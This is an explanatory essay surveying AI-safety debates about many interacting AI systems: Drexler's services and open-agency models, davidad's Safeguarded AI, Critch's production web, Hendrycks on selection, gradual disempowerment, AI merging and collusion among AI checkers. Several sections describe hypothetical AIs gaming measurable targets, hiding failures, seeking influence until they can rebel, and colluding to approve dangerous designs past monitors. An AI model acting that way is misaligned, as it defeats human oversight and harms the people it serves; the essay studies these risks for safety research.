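Training costs are a strong reason to build general systems, though Hanson was right that bigger systems aren't automatically better. If it costs $10 million to train a specialist for each job and $2 billion to train a general model, the general model is cheaper to train once it can do more than 200 jobs, and the economy has far more than that. Its advantage grows if learning one job helps with the next. Small specialist models are cheaper to run, so they should survive mainly where a task is narrow and people need it done millions of times a day.

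### An agent that makes money

In 2023 Drexler wrote that he still knew of no persuasive argument for building powerful unitary agents. A reader replied that many people would like an agent they can tell to earn money by any means, with little or no supervision. Services could do all the productive work in the economy, the reader argued, but they wouldn't earn money this way for an individual who just wants a bigger bank balance. Another reader thought people would want unified agents for defence, since a collection of services might respond too slowly to a hostile agent.

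Drexler had described a very similar money-making system in 2019 as an example of a dangerous agent, so he can't have thought that nobody would want one. The best reply is probably that an owner who has to pay for whatever the agent breaks will want to give it a budget, a deadline and a list of things it must not do, which makes it much more like a service. But this only works for damage that the owner has to pay for. If the agent makes its owner rich by defrauding strangers in another country, the owner may not want any limits.

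### The forecast against events

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report and concluded that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were nothing like what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single model could translate, summarise documents, write code and answer medical questions, and companies adapted it to particular jobs with further training and instructions. Drexler took this to show that general ability makes specialisation easier.

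He also admitted that language models had weakened his case. He had argued that a single general system would be too complicated to be attractive, but that argument now looked much less convincing. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He still thought the greatest danger would come from people who used AI recklessly or maliciously.

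This assessment seems a bit generous. If one model that does everything counts as many services because people ask it for many things, it is hard to imagine what would have counted against the forecast. Ngo had complained in 2019 that the concept of a "service" was fuzzy and might stop making sense for much more powerful AI. The original claims are easier to test.

| What Drexler claimed in 2019 | How it looks in late 2026 |
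|---|---|
| AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself | Right so far. AI does much of the work, but progress still comes mostly from training new models |
| Developers can release a fixed version of a system that no longer learns | Mostly right. Products may add a memory, but the underlying model usually stays the same |
| AI can learn from text what people approve of | Right about the ability. A model that can predict disapproval may still do the thing people disapprove of |
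| Developers will keep building separate systems for separate tasks | Mostly wrong. General models do most tasks, though specialists survive in some areas |
| General agents will offer no compelling value once services can do the same work | Wrong about what customers want |

The last row is the clearest failure. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. They can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects. Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. Looking after somebody's inbox has no natural end, so it isn't a bounded task like answering one email.

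*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to a recent book about extinction risk, says that companies are trying to build agents because users want them. Gwern predicted this in 2016. Services came before capable agents, as Drexler and most of his critics expected, but only by a few years, which gave the world very little time to prepare.

Drexler's picture fits large tasks better. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a piece of research and gives parts of it to other agents, which search at the same time. On Anthropic's own test, this system did about 90% better than a single agent running the same model as the lead agent. The work was divided among several agents, as in Drexler's picture, but they weren't specialists. Each was a general model, and the searchers differed mainly in which part of the question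 they had to answer.

### Roles in place of specialists

Drexler had already changed the model to allow for teams like this. In February 2023 he proposed the open agency model, which describes a set of roles and how they relate. Some AI systems generate many different plans, others criticise the plans and help people choose one, and others carry it out step by step with a budget and a schedule. Separate systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. He emphasised that systems don't need narrow abilities to divide the work this way, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles.

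This is a good reply to Ngo's point about shared faculties. The planner and the critic can both understand everything about bridges, and can even be copies of the same model, as long as they have different jobs. Drexler thought the approach suited work such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organisations already separate planning from auditing. He was happy with a single agent for driving a car or playing a board game.

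The change weakens one safeguard, though. In 2019 a translation service was safe partly because it was trained only to translate. A general model in the role of translator may be able to do many other things, so safety depends much more on what information the model gets, what it can do with its output, and whether its critics are independent enough to catch its mistakes.

### What researchers took up

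The report got plenty of attention from the people it was meant to persuade. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, promoted Shah's summary. The moderator disagreed with large parts of the report but called it one of the most interesting things written about alignment in the previous year. A later reviewer there was glad that Drexler had made a common set of intuitions concrete, but didn't think they were very good intuitions about AGI.

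A reader could accept much of Drexler's forecast and still have a reason to keep studying unified optimisers. Ngo thought Drexler's ideas were most valuable as a research agenda, and that AIs made of modular, bounded parts were worth investigating. But he thought technical researchers should concentrate on agents with unbounded goals, because such agents were more likely to cause a catastrophe. He held this view less confidently than his others. In his example, which used illustrative numbers, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points of risk, more than the 4.5 removed by reducing a 5% risk by nine tenths.

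There is little evidence that factored cognition descends from the services model, though it looks like an obvious descendant. Factored cognition is the idea that people or AI systems can solve a hard problem by breaking it into small questions, each of which someone can answer without seeing the whole. Shah compared Drexler's services to this idea and to iterated amplification, a training proposal that also relies on breaking questions down. He thought services were more likely to be able to do most things if factored cognition worked. Shah noticed a connection between existing ideas, but he didn't say that one had inspired the other.

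The link to David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, is much firmer. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* set out a plan for using very powerful AI without letting it act freely. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which davidad proofread, wrote that the name and "many high-level ideas" came from Drexler's open agency model. Davidad's post was online in December 2022, two months before Drexler published that model, so the ideas must have reached davidad before publication, perhaps in conversation or in a draft. The Alignment Forum's page on the *Open Agency Architecture* lists both men among the people behind the proposal.

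The plan separates understanding the world, deciding what people want, planning and acting. AI services called modellers write a mathematical model of the world, which people check. Others, called elicitors, help people say in the same mathematical language what must not happen. A planner then searches for a strategy, and a checking program must prove that the strategy keeps the probability of those outcomes low in every version of the model that people consider possible. People can then review the strategy and decide whether to use it.

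The requirements can be much simpler than a full account of human values. In davidad's example, a person can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, without understanding anything about music. Building the world model is the hard part. Kolly and Segerie describe it as one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, although davidad thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

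The plan also replaces MIRI's shutdown button with a timer. Each AI's reward turns negative if it runs past a deadline, so it has a reason to stop by itself. Kolly and Segerie suggest a deadline of about a week for the system in charge of overall strategy and a minute for the narrow agents that carry out its instructions. With these deadlines, the AIs are bounded services in almost exactly Drexler's sense.

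But the purpose of the plan comes from the older picture. davidad wanted to "end the acute risk period", which means reaching a point where nobody can cause a catastrophe by building a misaligned AI. Kolly and Segerie call the way to do this a "pivotal process", and it would do much the same job as Yudkowsky's pivotal act. davidad also accepted that one part of the system, the planner, would probably have to be something like an AGI, as Ngo had warned about the overseer. However, this AGI would work towards a formally specified goal, and nobody would use its plans without a proof. So the main research project to come out of Drexler's ideas used an organisation of AI services for a job first imagined for a single AI.

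The plan then got public money when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, made davidad the director of a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its budget was £59 million, according to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in jobs such as balancing an electricity grid. In a note from March 2024, davidad wrote that the programme had largely replaced the earlier plan but was still an open agency architecture. Drexler therefore influenced a funded research programme, though mainly through his later work on open agencies.

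The programme has since changed direction. Nora Ammann, who took over from davidad, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training models to building mathematical tools. An international agreement to use gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The tools are for "fleets of AI agents" that write software and prove it correct, while a small human team checks the specifications. This is quite close to the organised AI labour that Drexler had in mind, but Ammann attributes the new direction to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics.

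## Why might aligning every system separately not be enough?

Drexler worried that a collection of AI services might come to act like an agent. But a collection of AI systems could also do enormous harm without acting like one or any member disobeying anyone. If that is right, solving alignment in the usual sense, so that every AI does what its principal wants, might not prevent that harm.

### Two companies and a safety test

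Imagine two companies are about to release competing products. Each has an AI that decides whether to test its company's product fully or cut the safety testing, and each AI is perfectly aligned with its company's owners. The table shows what each company's owners get, with the first company's result first.

| | Second company tests fully | Second company cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| First company tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
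| First company cuts testing | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy, with cutting in place of defecting. Cutting gives a company a higher payoff whatever the other company does, so both AIs cut, and each group of owners gets 1 when both could have had 3.

An agent facing its copy could perhaps reason that the copy would make the same choice as itself, but two AIs from different developers can't assume this about each other.

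Neither AI has made a mistake. Each can see exactly where this is heading, but if it tested fully on its own, its owners would get nothing. The owners would actually be better off with less devoted AIs. If each AI ignored its owners' interests and tested fully with probability *q*, independently of the other, each company would get on average

1 + 3*q* − *q*²

This comes to 1 if the AIs never test, 2.25 if they test half the time, and 3 if they always test.

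The table also leaves out everyone who owns neither company. If an untested product injures strangers who can't sue, the AIs have no reason to count the injuries.

So aligning each AI separately doesn't guarantee a good result, even for the people the AIs serve. That doesn't make a bad result likely. Real companies can sign contracts, ask for regulation and deal with each other repeatedly, and much of the dispute is about how much these options would help.

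### Hanson's society of minds

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives an early and very detailed picture of minds under competition. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. In Critch and Krueger's summary, human-like emulations do most of the work in the economy after being modified and selected for valuable work. As in Bostrom's multipolar outcomes, wages fall to about the cost of the machine. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and they spend most of their waking lives working. Ordinary humans live off their investments.

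Ems start out with human values because they are copies of humans, so the usual fear of a machine with an alien goal hardly applies. But competition still determines which minds exist and how they spend their time. An em that insists on a shorter working week will lose its job to one that doesn't. Hanson meant this as a forecast and didn't think ems' lives would necessarily be bad. Still, nobody chose the world the book describes, even though each mind in it is quite like us.

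### When AIs pursue what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) also imagines a world of many AIs, but one in which the AIs themselves go wrong. He thought the usual image of a single malicious AI surprising its creators was probably mistaken, and told a story in two parts.

The first part starts from the fact that machines are easier to train to pursue things people can measure. A police force can train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, because that figure is always available, while actual crime prevention is harder to measure. At first the AI lowers the figure by preventing crime, but eventually it finds that it can also do so by suppressing complaints and hiding the force's failures. Something similar happens with company profits and with laws that are supposed to help voters. People fix some of these problems, but the work becomes too complicated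 for them, so they hand it to more AIs, which also pursue something measurable. People get richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the second part, training produces some AIs that seek influence. These are hard to weed out, because doing good work is an excellent way to gain influence, so an AI that wants it will do well on whatever test its developers set. These AIs behave well as long as people could still recover from a rebellion. Then a war or a serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seekers no longer gain anything by cooperating.

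Christiano presented both parts as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Intent alignment means getting an AI to try to do what its principal wants. So neither part is an example of aligned AIs failing together, even though neither contains a singleton. He thought the basic problems would be much the same in a very fast takeoff, except that they would occur inside one laboratory.

Christiano therefore replaced the picture of a lone AI but kept the research problem that came with it. In another online debate, a defender of alignment research also thought a single superintelligence was unlikely, but thought this made little difference to the standard arguments. The main change was that in a world with many AIs, safe ones have to be nearly as capable as unsafe ones, or people will use the unsafe ones. The other side replied that if developers can build many prototypes and discard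 the bad ones, they don't have to get the design right the first time, and much of MIRI's older research becomes less useful.

### Counting people and machines

Critch and Krueger thought that a world with many AIs also called for different research, because of what they called the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a laboratory builds a very powerful AI that one person can direct successfully. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the builders may disagree about what to do with the AI. The laboratory will also want to sell copies, and its rivals will try to build their own. A method that works for one person and one AI will therefore soon have to work for many people and many AIs.

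They sorted 29 research directions by the number of people and AI systems involved.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or institution | 12 directions, including preference learning | 8 directions, including learning with people overseeing a hierarchy of systems |
| Several people or institutions | 5 directions, including shared control over whether a system runs | 4 directions, including equilibria between systems that are compatible with human needs |

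The case that worried them most has the fewest entries. This is understandable, because they expected research on one person and one AI to help with the harder cases. It may also reflect how little existing work there was to build on.

In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A releases a powerful AI that lacks one important ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that happens to supply that ability, and Group A's system finds and uses the algorithm. The system is now too powerful for anyone to stop, but neither group built a system like that, and nobody has checked whether people can survive it. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own incentives.

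Critch and Krueger didn't claim to know whether people would cope. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when governments agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. A pessimist can cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in a way the firms hadn't expected. Critch and Krueger concluded that researchers should work out the technical side of many people using many AIs before the world urgently needs it. This is sensible advice even for an optimist, provided the work doesn't take too much away from alignment.

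### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch told a story about how an economy of AIs could kill everyone.

Technology firms start selling software that helps managers run companies. It ends up doing most of the managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they trade more and more with each other. They come to include mines, builders, power suppliers and factories that can make almost anything, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become extremely cheap, which makes it very hard to win a lawsuit against the companies. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something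 is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies keep producing and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changed the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate too and governments demand more detailed reports from the companies, but countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. All the versions end the same way. He called this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind.

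Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explained that in such cases it makes more sense to look at roles and market structure than at what particular firms do. Relevant questions include whether there are monopolies and whether companies have captured their regulators.

On this view, someone who wants to prevent the disaster can give each AI a strong preference against human extinction or reduce the competitive pressure to produce. Critch thought both were valuable and arguably necessary. In his military example, two countries each build an AI to detect attacks and threaten total retaliation, and one day a detector malfunctions. More reliable detectors would help, and so would a relationship in which neither side's safety depends on threatening to annihilate the other. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't necessarily help, since they may be acting on false information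 from the detector.

The production web scenario assumes that companies and governments almost always make the most efficient change available. One reader who had everyone they mentored study the post still thought this was its weak point. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes revolt. These delays could give people years to react or only postpone the same outcome.

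### Selection and gradual disempowerment

In Critch's story the same firms gradually change how they operate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put more weight on which AIs survive. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he pointed out that evolution can occur outside biology, in any population whose members differ, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates. AI systems can meet all of these conditions. Companies and armies under pressure will copy the AIs that give them an edge, which may be those that deceive people, gain power, and take over human jobs.

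Suppose 1% of the AI agents in a market break rules when they can get away with it, and this lets them spread 20% faster than the others in each generation. They will be the majority after 26 generations. If a generation lasts a month, this takes a little over two years, and no individual AI has to change its goals. Aligning 99 out of 100 agents therefore doesn't solve the problem if customers keep buying more copies of the unaligned one.

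However, people do the selecting, and they have bred dogs that are much friendlier than wolves. Selection also doesn't have to work against human values. It favours agents that gather resources and plan for the long run, and an agent can do both on behalf of people. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where bad behaviour helps an AI compete and customers can't see it, as when an AI wins contracts by lying.

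*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, pays most of the taxes and fights the wars, a state can neglect its citizens without becoming weaker, much as some oil-rich governments can. The different kinds of influence also support each other, so people who have lost their economic power will find it harder to defend their political power, and vice versa.

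In this scenario, an AI could faithfully serve a ministry that has less and less reason to care about the public. The scenario doesn't require an AI that secretly seeks influence, as the second half of Christiano's story does, or depend mainly on companies trading with each other, as Critch's does. People could partly offset the loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe by owning shares in AI companies or securing strong legal rights in advance. It is hard to say whether those rights would last, since the institutions that enforce them would no longer need people.

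### Would aligned AIs bargain their way out?

Christiano replied to Critch that the AIs in the production web weren't aligned. Shareholders want some of the profits, and they also want oxygen, so an AI that really served them wouldn't keep building factories until the oxygen ran out. If food became very scarce, it would put as much effort into getting food as other systems put into getting electricity. Long before that, it would explain to the board what was happening. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought the story was about ordinary misalignment.

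Christiano accepted that competition could force companies to invest nearly everything they earned. But their owners could still choose what to do with the proceeds, and he thought looking after people would cost a fast-growing economy very little. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income, while one group saves 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, the group's share of total wealth will have fallen by a bit less than a third, though Christiano estimated roughly half. Either way, the group will be thousands of times richer than when it started.

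Aligned AIs could also change the game. In the safety-testing example, no AI can help its owners by testing alone, but it can advise them to support a law that fines any company 2.5 for cutting. Under that law, a company whose rival tests gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by cutting. If its rival cuts, it gets 0 by testing and −1.5 by cutting. Testing is better either way, so both companies test and get 3 each. Without the law they get 1 each, so both AIs should recommend it.

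Carl Shulman, who has also written a lot about AI risk, made the same argument about governments. An honest superintelligent adviser would tell leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. Only a few governments would have to agree, because the United States, its allies and China control a large share of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry. These governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and they have avoided nuclear war. If an agreement required better theories of bargaining, Shulman and Kosoy thought aligned AIs could help develop them. On this view, aligning individual systems is the main obstacle, because people who manage it will have excellent help with everything else.

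Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive might start by checking its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board asks for fewer checks. The AI warns that it will serve the board less well without them, but the board tells it to go ahead because competitors have done the same. Every board wishes they would all stop cutting checks, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may be an obstacle. Critch called this a bargaining failure. Christiano called it a textbook case of misalignment, since alignment research is supposed to prevent an AI from keeping the board content while drifting away from what the board really wants.

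This is partly a disagreement about what "aligned" means. Critch uses it for an AI that follows instructions, while Christiano uses it for one that looks after its principal's interests. By Christiano's standard, which seems better, the production web does contain misaligned AIs. But the AIs in the safety-testing example meet even that standard, and their owners still lose unless someone passes the law.

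Critch also thought that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate better than the societies themselves could, because "make more" is an easier goal to agree on than the full range of human values. Christiano asked for an example, since an American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese manufacturers would lose out to one that sold them, and it was unclear why competition would favour giving them away. Critch replied that companies could still make deals that benefited both, but he didn't explain why governments would be so much worse at this.

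His claim about what a bargain requires is better supported. Suppose the two companies have no law to rely on and face the same choice every three months. Each promises to test until it catches the other cutting testing, and then to cut its own forever. If each notices cheating after one round, both do better by keeping the promise as long as there is at least a 50% chance of another round each time. If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the chance has to be at least 79%. So the companies need inspectors, and they need to expect a long future together. A company that thinks it will win the race within six months has too little time for such a bargain and little motive to keep it.

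Institutions are usually slow to build. The Montreal Protocol came 14 years after the discovery about the ozone layer, which was quick for diplomacy but would be far too slow if AI systems could transform an economy in two years. AI advisers could speed up drafting and inspections, but legislatures would still have to vote and rivals would still have to let inspectors in.

Another participant in the debate described a war that could start even with well-meaning AIs. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that have done very well elsewhere but are bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend threats that leave no room to back down, and both sides carry them out. Shulman thought that an AI good enough for leaders to trust with nuclear weapons would foresee this. The other participant replied that leaders might wrongly assume that an AI that beats them at most things will beat them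 at this too.

Christiano and Shulman seem right about scenarios that unfold slowly, where honest and capable advisers would have years to warn people. Their argument is weaker if a crisis lasts only hours, or if the advisers become good at starting conflicts before they become good at preventing them. It also gives little reassurance to people without AI, shares or a vote, because a bargain between everyone else's aligned AIs could leave them out.

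### Which research each side wanted

| Work | Do the AIs serve their principals? | What causes the harm | Research it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | No | AIs pursue measurable targets or seek influence | Intent alignment |
| Critch and Krueger | Not necessarily | Many people and AIs interact without preparation | All four combinations of people and AIs, with early work on many of both |
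| Critch | Well enough for owners to keep using them | Competition to produce, or mutual threats | Bargaining, fairness, transparency and the behaviour of groups of AIs |
| Hendrycks | Some do, but others may spread faster | Selection under competitive pressure | Safer motives, limits on what AIs may do, and institutions that reward cooperation |
| Kulveit and colleagues | They can | Institutions stop needing people | Ways to measure and protect human influence across society |

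Critch argued most bluntly that the field focused too much on alignment. Nearly everyone who worried about extinction, he said, was working on alignment, and hardly any of them were working on cooperation. He expected technology companies to spend heavily on making AIs do what the companies wanted, so one more alignment researcher would add little. Work on agreements between competitors had no such funding. A 2020 paper on cooperative AI by Allan Dafoe and researchers at DeepMind was an encouraging exception.

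Christiano doubted that companies would solve alignment on their own. Few people were working on it in 2021, and a field can't grow immediately when money arrives. Companies might also be satisfied with an AI that only seemed to do a good job, as the boards are in Critch's story. Christiano favoured helping people and institutions cooperate, but doubted that research on training groups of AIs together was a good way to do it. Shulman had similar doubts and thought the most important agreements would be between people, while they were still developing the technology.

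Rohin Shah thought the production web would no longer be plausible if people fixed either alignment or coordination. He guessed that an extra technical researcher would do slightly more good working on alignment, but that the researcher's own interests mattered more. Critch agreed. He was trying to recruit newcomers who hadn't yet chosen a subject, not asking Christiano or anyone else to leave alignment. He expected people worried about extinction to keep neglecting the problems of many users and many AIs for at least another three to five years.

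## Would many AI systems end up acting as one?

Critch worried that AI systems would bargain too badly to prevent a disaster, while other researchers have worried that they would bargain extremely well, but only with each other. The many AIs would then act as a single decision-maker, and someone who had been preparing for a lone superintelligence could keep working much as before. Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) quotes Yudkowsky drawing roughly this lesson, that people who can't do something safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it safely with two or more.

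AIs could come to act as one by merging their goals, by predicting each other well enough to cooperate, or by being copies of the same model. An objection to one of these routes often doesn't apply to the others.

### Merging goals

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to work together. They can trade, which means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of this but creates agency costs, the costs of getting managers and staff to do what the owners want. Dai thought two AIs would face the same choice, but merging would be much cheaper for them. They could build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and give it everything they own. The new AI would have no private aims, so there would be no agency costs.

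Suppose two AIs want the same mine for different purposes, and the mine is worth far more whole than divided. The last column gives each AI's utility a weight of one half.

| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight over the mine | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| They divide it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It serves only the first AI's purpose | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| It serves only the second AI's purpose | 0 | 10 | 5 |

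The two AIs disagree about which of the last two outcomes is best. An AI that maximises the average cares only that the mine stays whole, so it can toss a coin to decide which purpose the mine serves. Both original AIs should welcome this, since the toss is worth 5 to each on average and dividing the mine is worth only 4. The pair has become a unified optimiser, which a group that decides by majority vote may never be.

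If the AIs stayed separate, the coin toss would need an enforcer, because the loser gets 0 and could get 2 by fighting. After a merger, there is no separate loser who could fight. The AIs would need enforcement only while building the new AI, when each has to check that the new AI has the agreed utility function and that the other side hands over its assets. Dai thought these checks would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. AIs that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the changes. But once only two groups were left, there would be no third party, so the process might stop just short of a singleton.

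Agreeing on the weights is hard. If the first AI's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, serving only its purpose scores 6 and nothing else scores more than 4. The second AI then gets 0 for certain and would rather fight. Each side also has a reason to arm itself before the talks, because an AI that could do more damage can demand a larger weight. In an online discussion of Dai's idea, one participant expected this to cause an arms race. Another replied that the AIs would foresee the whole race, work out who would win and skip to the result. They could do that only if they agreed about who would win, and an AI with a secret weapon may be unable to prove it has one without giving the secret away.

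Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a catastrophic failure of bargaining between AIs is an existential risk in its own right, and that aligning each AI doesn't sufficiently address it. For example, two AIs might each commit in advance to accept no less than 60% of some prize, hoping to gain the upper hand. Their demands add up to 120%, so the AIs fight, although both would have preferred almost any division of the prize to fighting.

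The two sides may also disagree about facts. Dai had suggested averaging their beliefs as well as their utilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that this is generally not the best deal available. To reach a deal that can't be changed to look better to one side without looking worse to the other, the machine must judge each side's interests by that side's own beliefs, and give more priority over time to whichever side better predicts the machine's observations. Suppose the two AIs start with equal weights, and the first gives a 90% chance to finding copper in the mine while the second gives it 10%. If the machine finds copper, it multiplies the weights by 0.9 and 0.1, so the first AI now has 90% of the priority. Both sides accept this because each expects its own predictions to be better. The result is a single but unusual agent, whose future priorities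 depend on which side turns out to be right.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai drew two conclusions for safety research. Hanson had argued that people could live like retirees among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need such laws, so working to preserve today's legal institutions would probably be futile. He also pointed out that an AI that lets people shut it down seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. Corrigibility could therefore put an AI at a disadvantage, and researchers who want safe AIs to stay competitive would have to make sure those AIs can still make deals.

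The argument that AIs would merge assumes that they have utility functions and can show them to each other. A current language model has billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to read a list of preferences off them, so there are no explicit utility functions to average. Two such models could try to train a joint successor, but to do so safely they would first have to solve the alignment problem, making sure that training gave the successor the goal they had agreed on. Merging may therefore come quite late, and looser kinds of cooperation seem more urgent.

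### Predicting each other

In Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the argument, the AI systems cooperate without merging. He imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. Each can reason about the others' code well enough to tell which of them would keep a promise. The programs in MIRI's work on the prisoner's dilemma did this with proofs. Humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't take part in these agreements. Yudkowsky thought the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

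He thought the same problem would ruin schemes in which one AI checks another's work. Suppose one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approves a dangerous design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a strong reason to approve.

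The people Yudkowsky was arguing against often have a political model in mind. According to *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, the book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* considers the same hope for a world where no laboratory has much of a lead, but argues that AIs with conflicting goals would still side with each other against people.

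AI systems might not need a firm alliance to overpower people. The Spanish conquistadors fought one another while conquering the Americas, but this did not save the people they conquered. On the other hand, if AI systems did form an alliance, even a partly aligned member could bargain for people, who wouldn't have to understand the negotiations.

Christiano illustrated the worry about collusion with a simple game. Two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1, but if the other agent intervenes, that agent gains 1 and the thief loses 2. If they meet only once, each would stop the other, so neither should steal. But they can both steal daily without interfering if they meet every day. The prospect of future thefts gives them a reason to keep this arrangement, just as the prospect of future rounds could give the two companies in the safety-testing example a reason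 to keep their promise.

Christiano then tried removing the conditions that let the agents coordinate, such as repeated meetings and communication, but kept finding other ways they might do it. A cautious designer might conclude that a system with one part optimised for X and another for Y will pursue some mixture of X and Y, and never the third outcome that competition between the parts was meant to produce.

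But Christiano wasn't convinced that collusion was so hard to avoid, because the argument assumes that the agents care about what happens later. Ordinary training scores a model only on the current example. If stopping a theft scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, training pushes the model towards stopping it, even if a habit of ignoring thefts would have brought better opportunities later. In an idealised setting, this kind of training is mathematically guaranteed to produce a model that eventually does about as well, on average, as any fixed alternative would have done on the same examples. A model that kept giving up points to protect an accomplice would violate that guarantee.

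This was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now. Companies now train agents on long tasks and often reward them for the final result, so an agent can gain by letting something pass early on. The guarantee also depends on a simplifying assumption that real neural networks don't satisfy. Designers can still apply the argument by rewarding an AI checker for each separate judgement and never for how the whole project turns out.

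### How fragile is collusion?

Drexler's broader reply was that collusion depends on circumstances, most of which designers can choose. He says Minsky urged him to publish this argument around 1990. It appeared as chapter 20 of his 2019 report and as an essay in 2022, and he restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
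| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Effect of a defector | The scheme can survive one | One is enough to ruin it |
| Histories and objectives | They are similar | They differ or conflict |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few fixed channels |
| Decisions | The systems meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision stands alone and the others see little of it |
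| Knowledge of the situation | All the systems share it | Each system lacks much of it |

Drexler thought designers would often choose the right-hand column anyway. Competing proposals tend to produce better answers, independent critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that treats every question as new gives more stable results.

Suppose a dangerous plan succeeds only if every checker keeps quiet, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If the checkers decide independently, ten of them will all keep quiet about 35% of the time, and thirty about 4% of the time. So a group of quite untrustworthy checkers can be fairly trustworthy as a whole. But if the thirty are copies that always make the same decision, the chance that they all keep quiet is still 90%.

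Yudkowsky replied to Drexler's essay that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubristic to expect that people could get them to defect. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. AIs whose job is to detect each other's deceptions, he argued, have to think about minds and deception all the time. This is a good point, because an AI needs much the same skills to monitor other AIs well as to collude with them.

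Drexler replied that he was claiming only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that doesn't would not refute him. His logic is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer much in choosing an arrangement. Another researcher in the discussion accepted Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups, but agreed with Yudkowsky about two superintelligent AIs debating without constraints. This middle position seems the most plausible. If it is right, researchers should find out which of Drexler's conditions matter most, and how far they hold as AIs become more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions between AI systems, wants to support work on almost exactly this question, including how collusion depends on the number of agents, their similarity and the ways they communicate.

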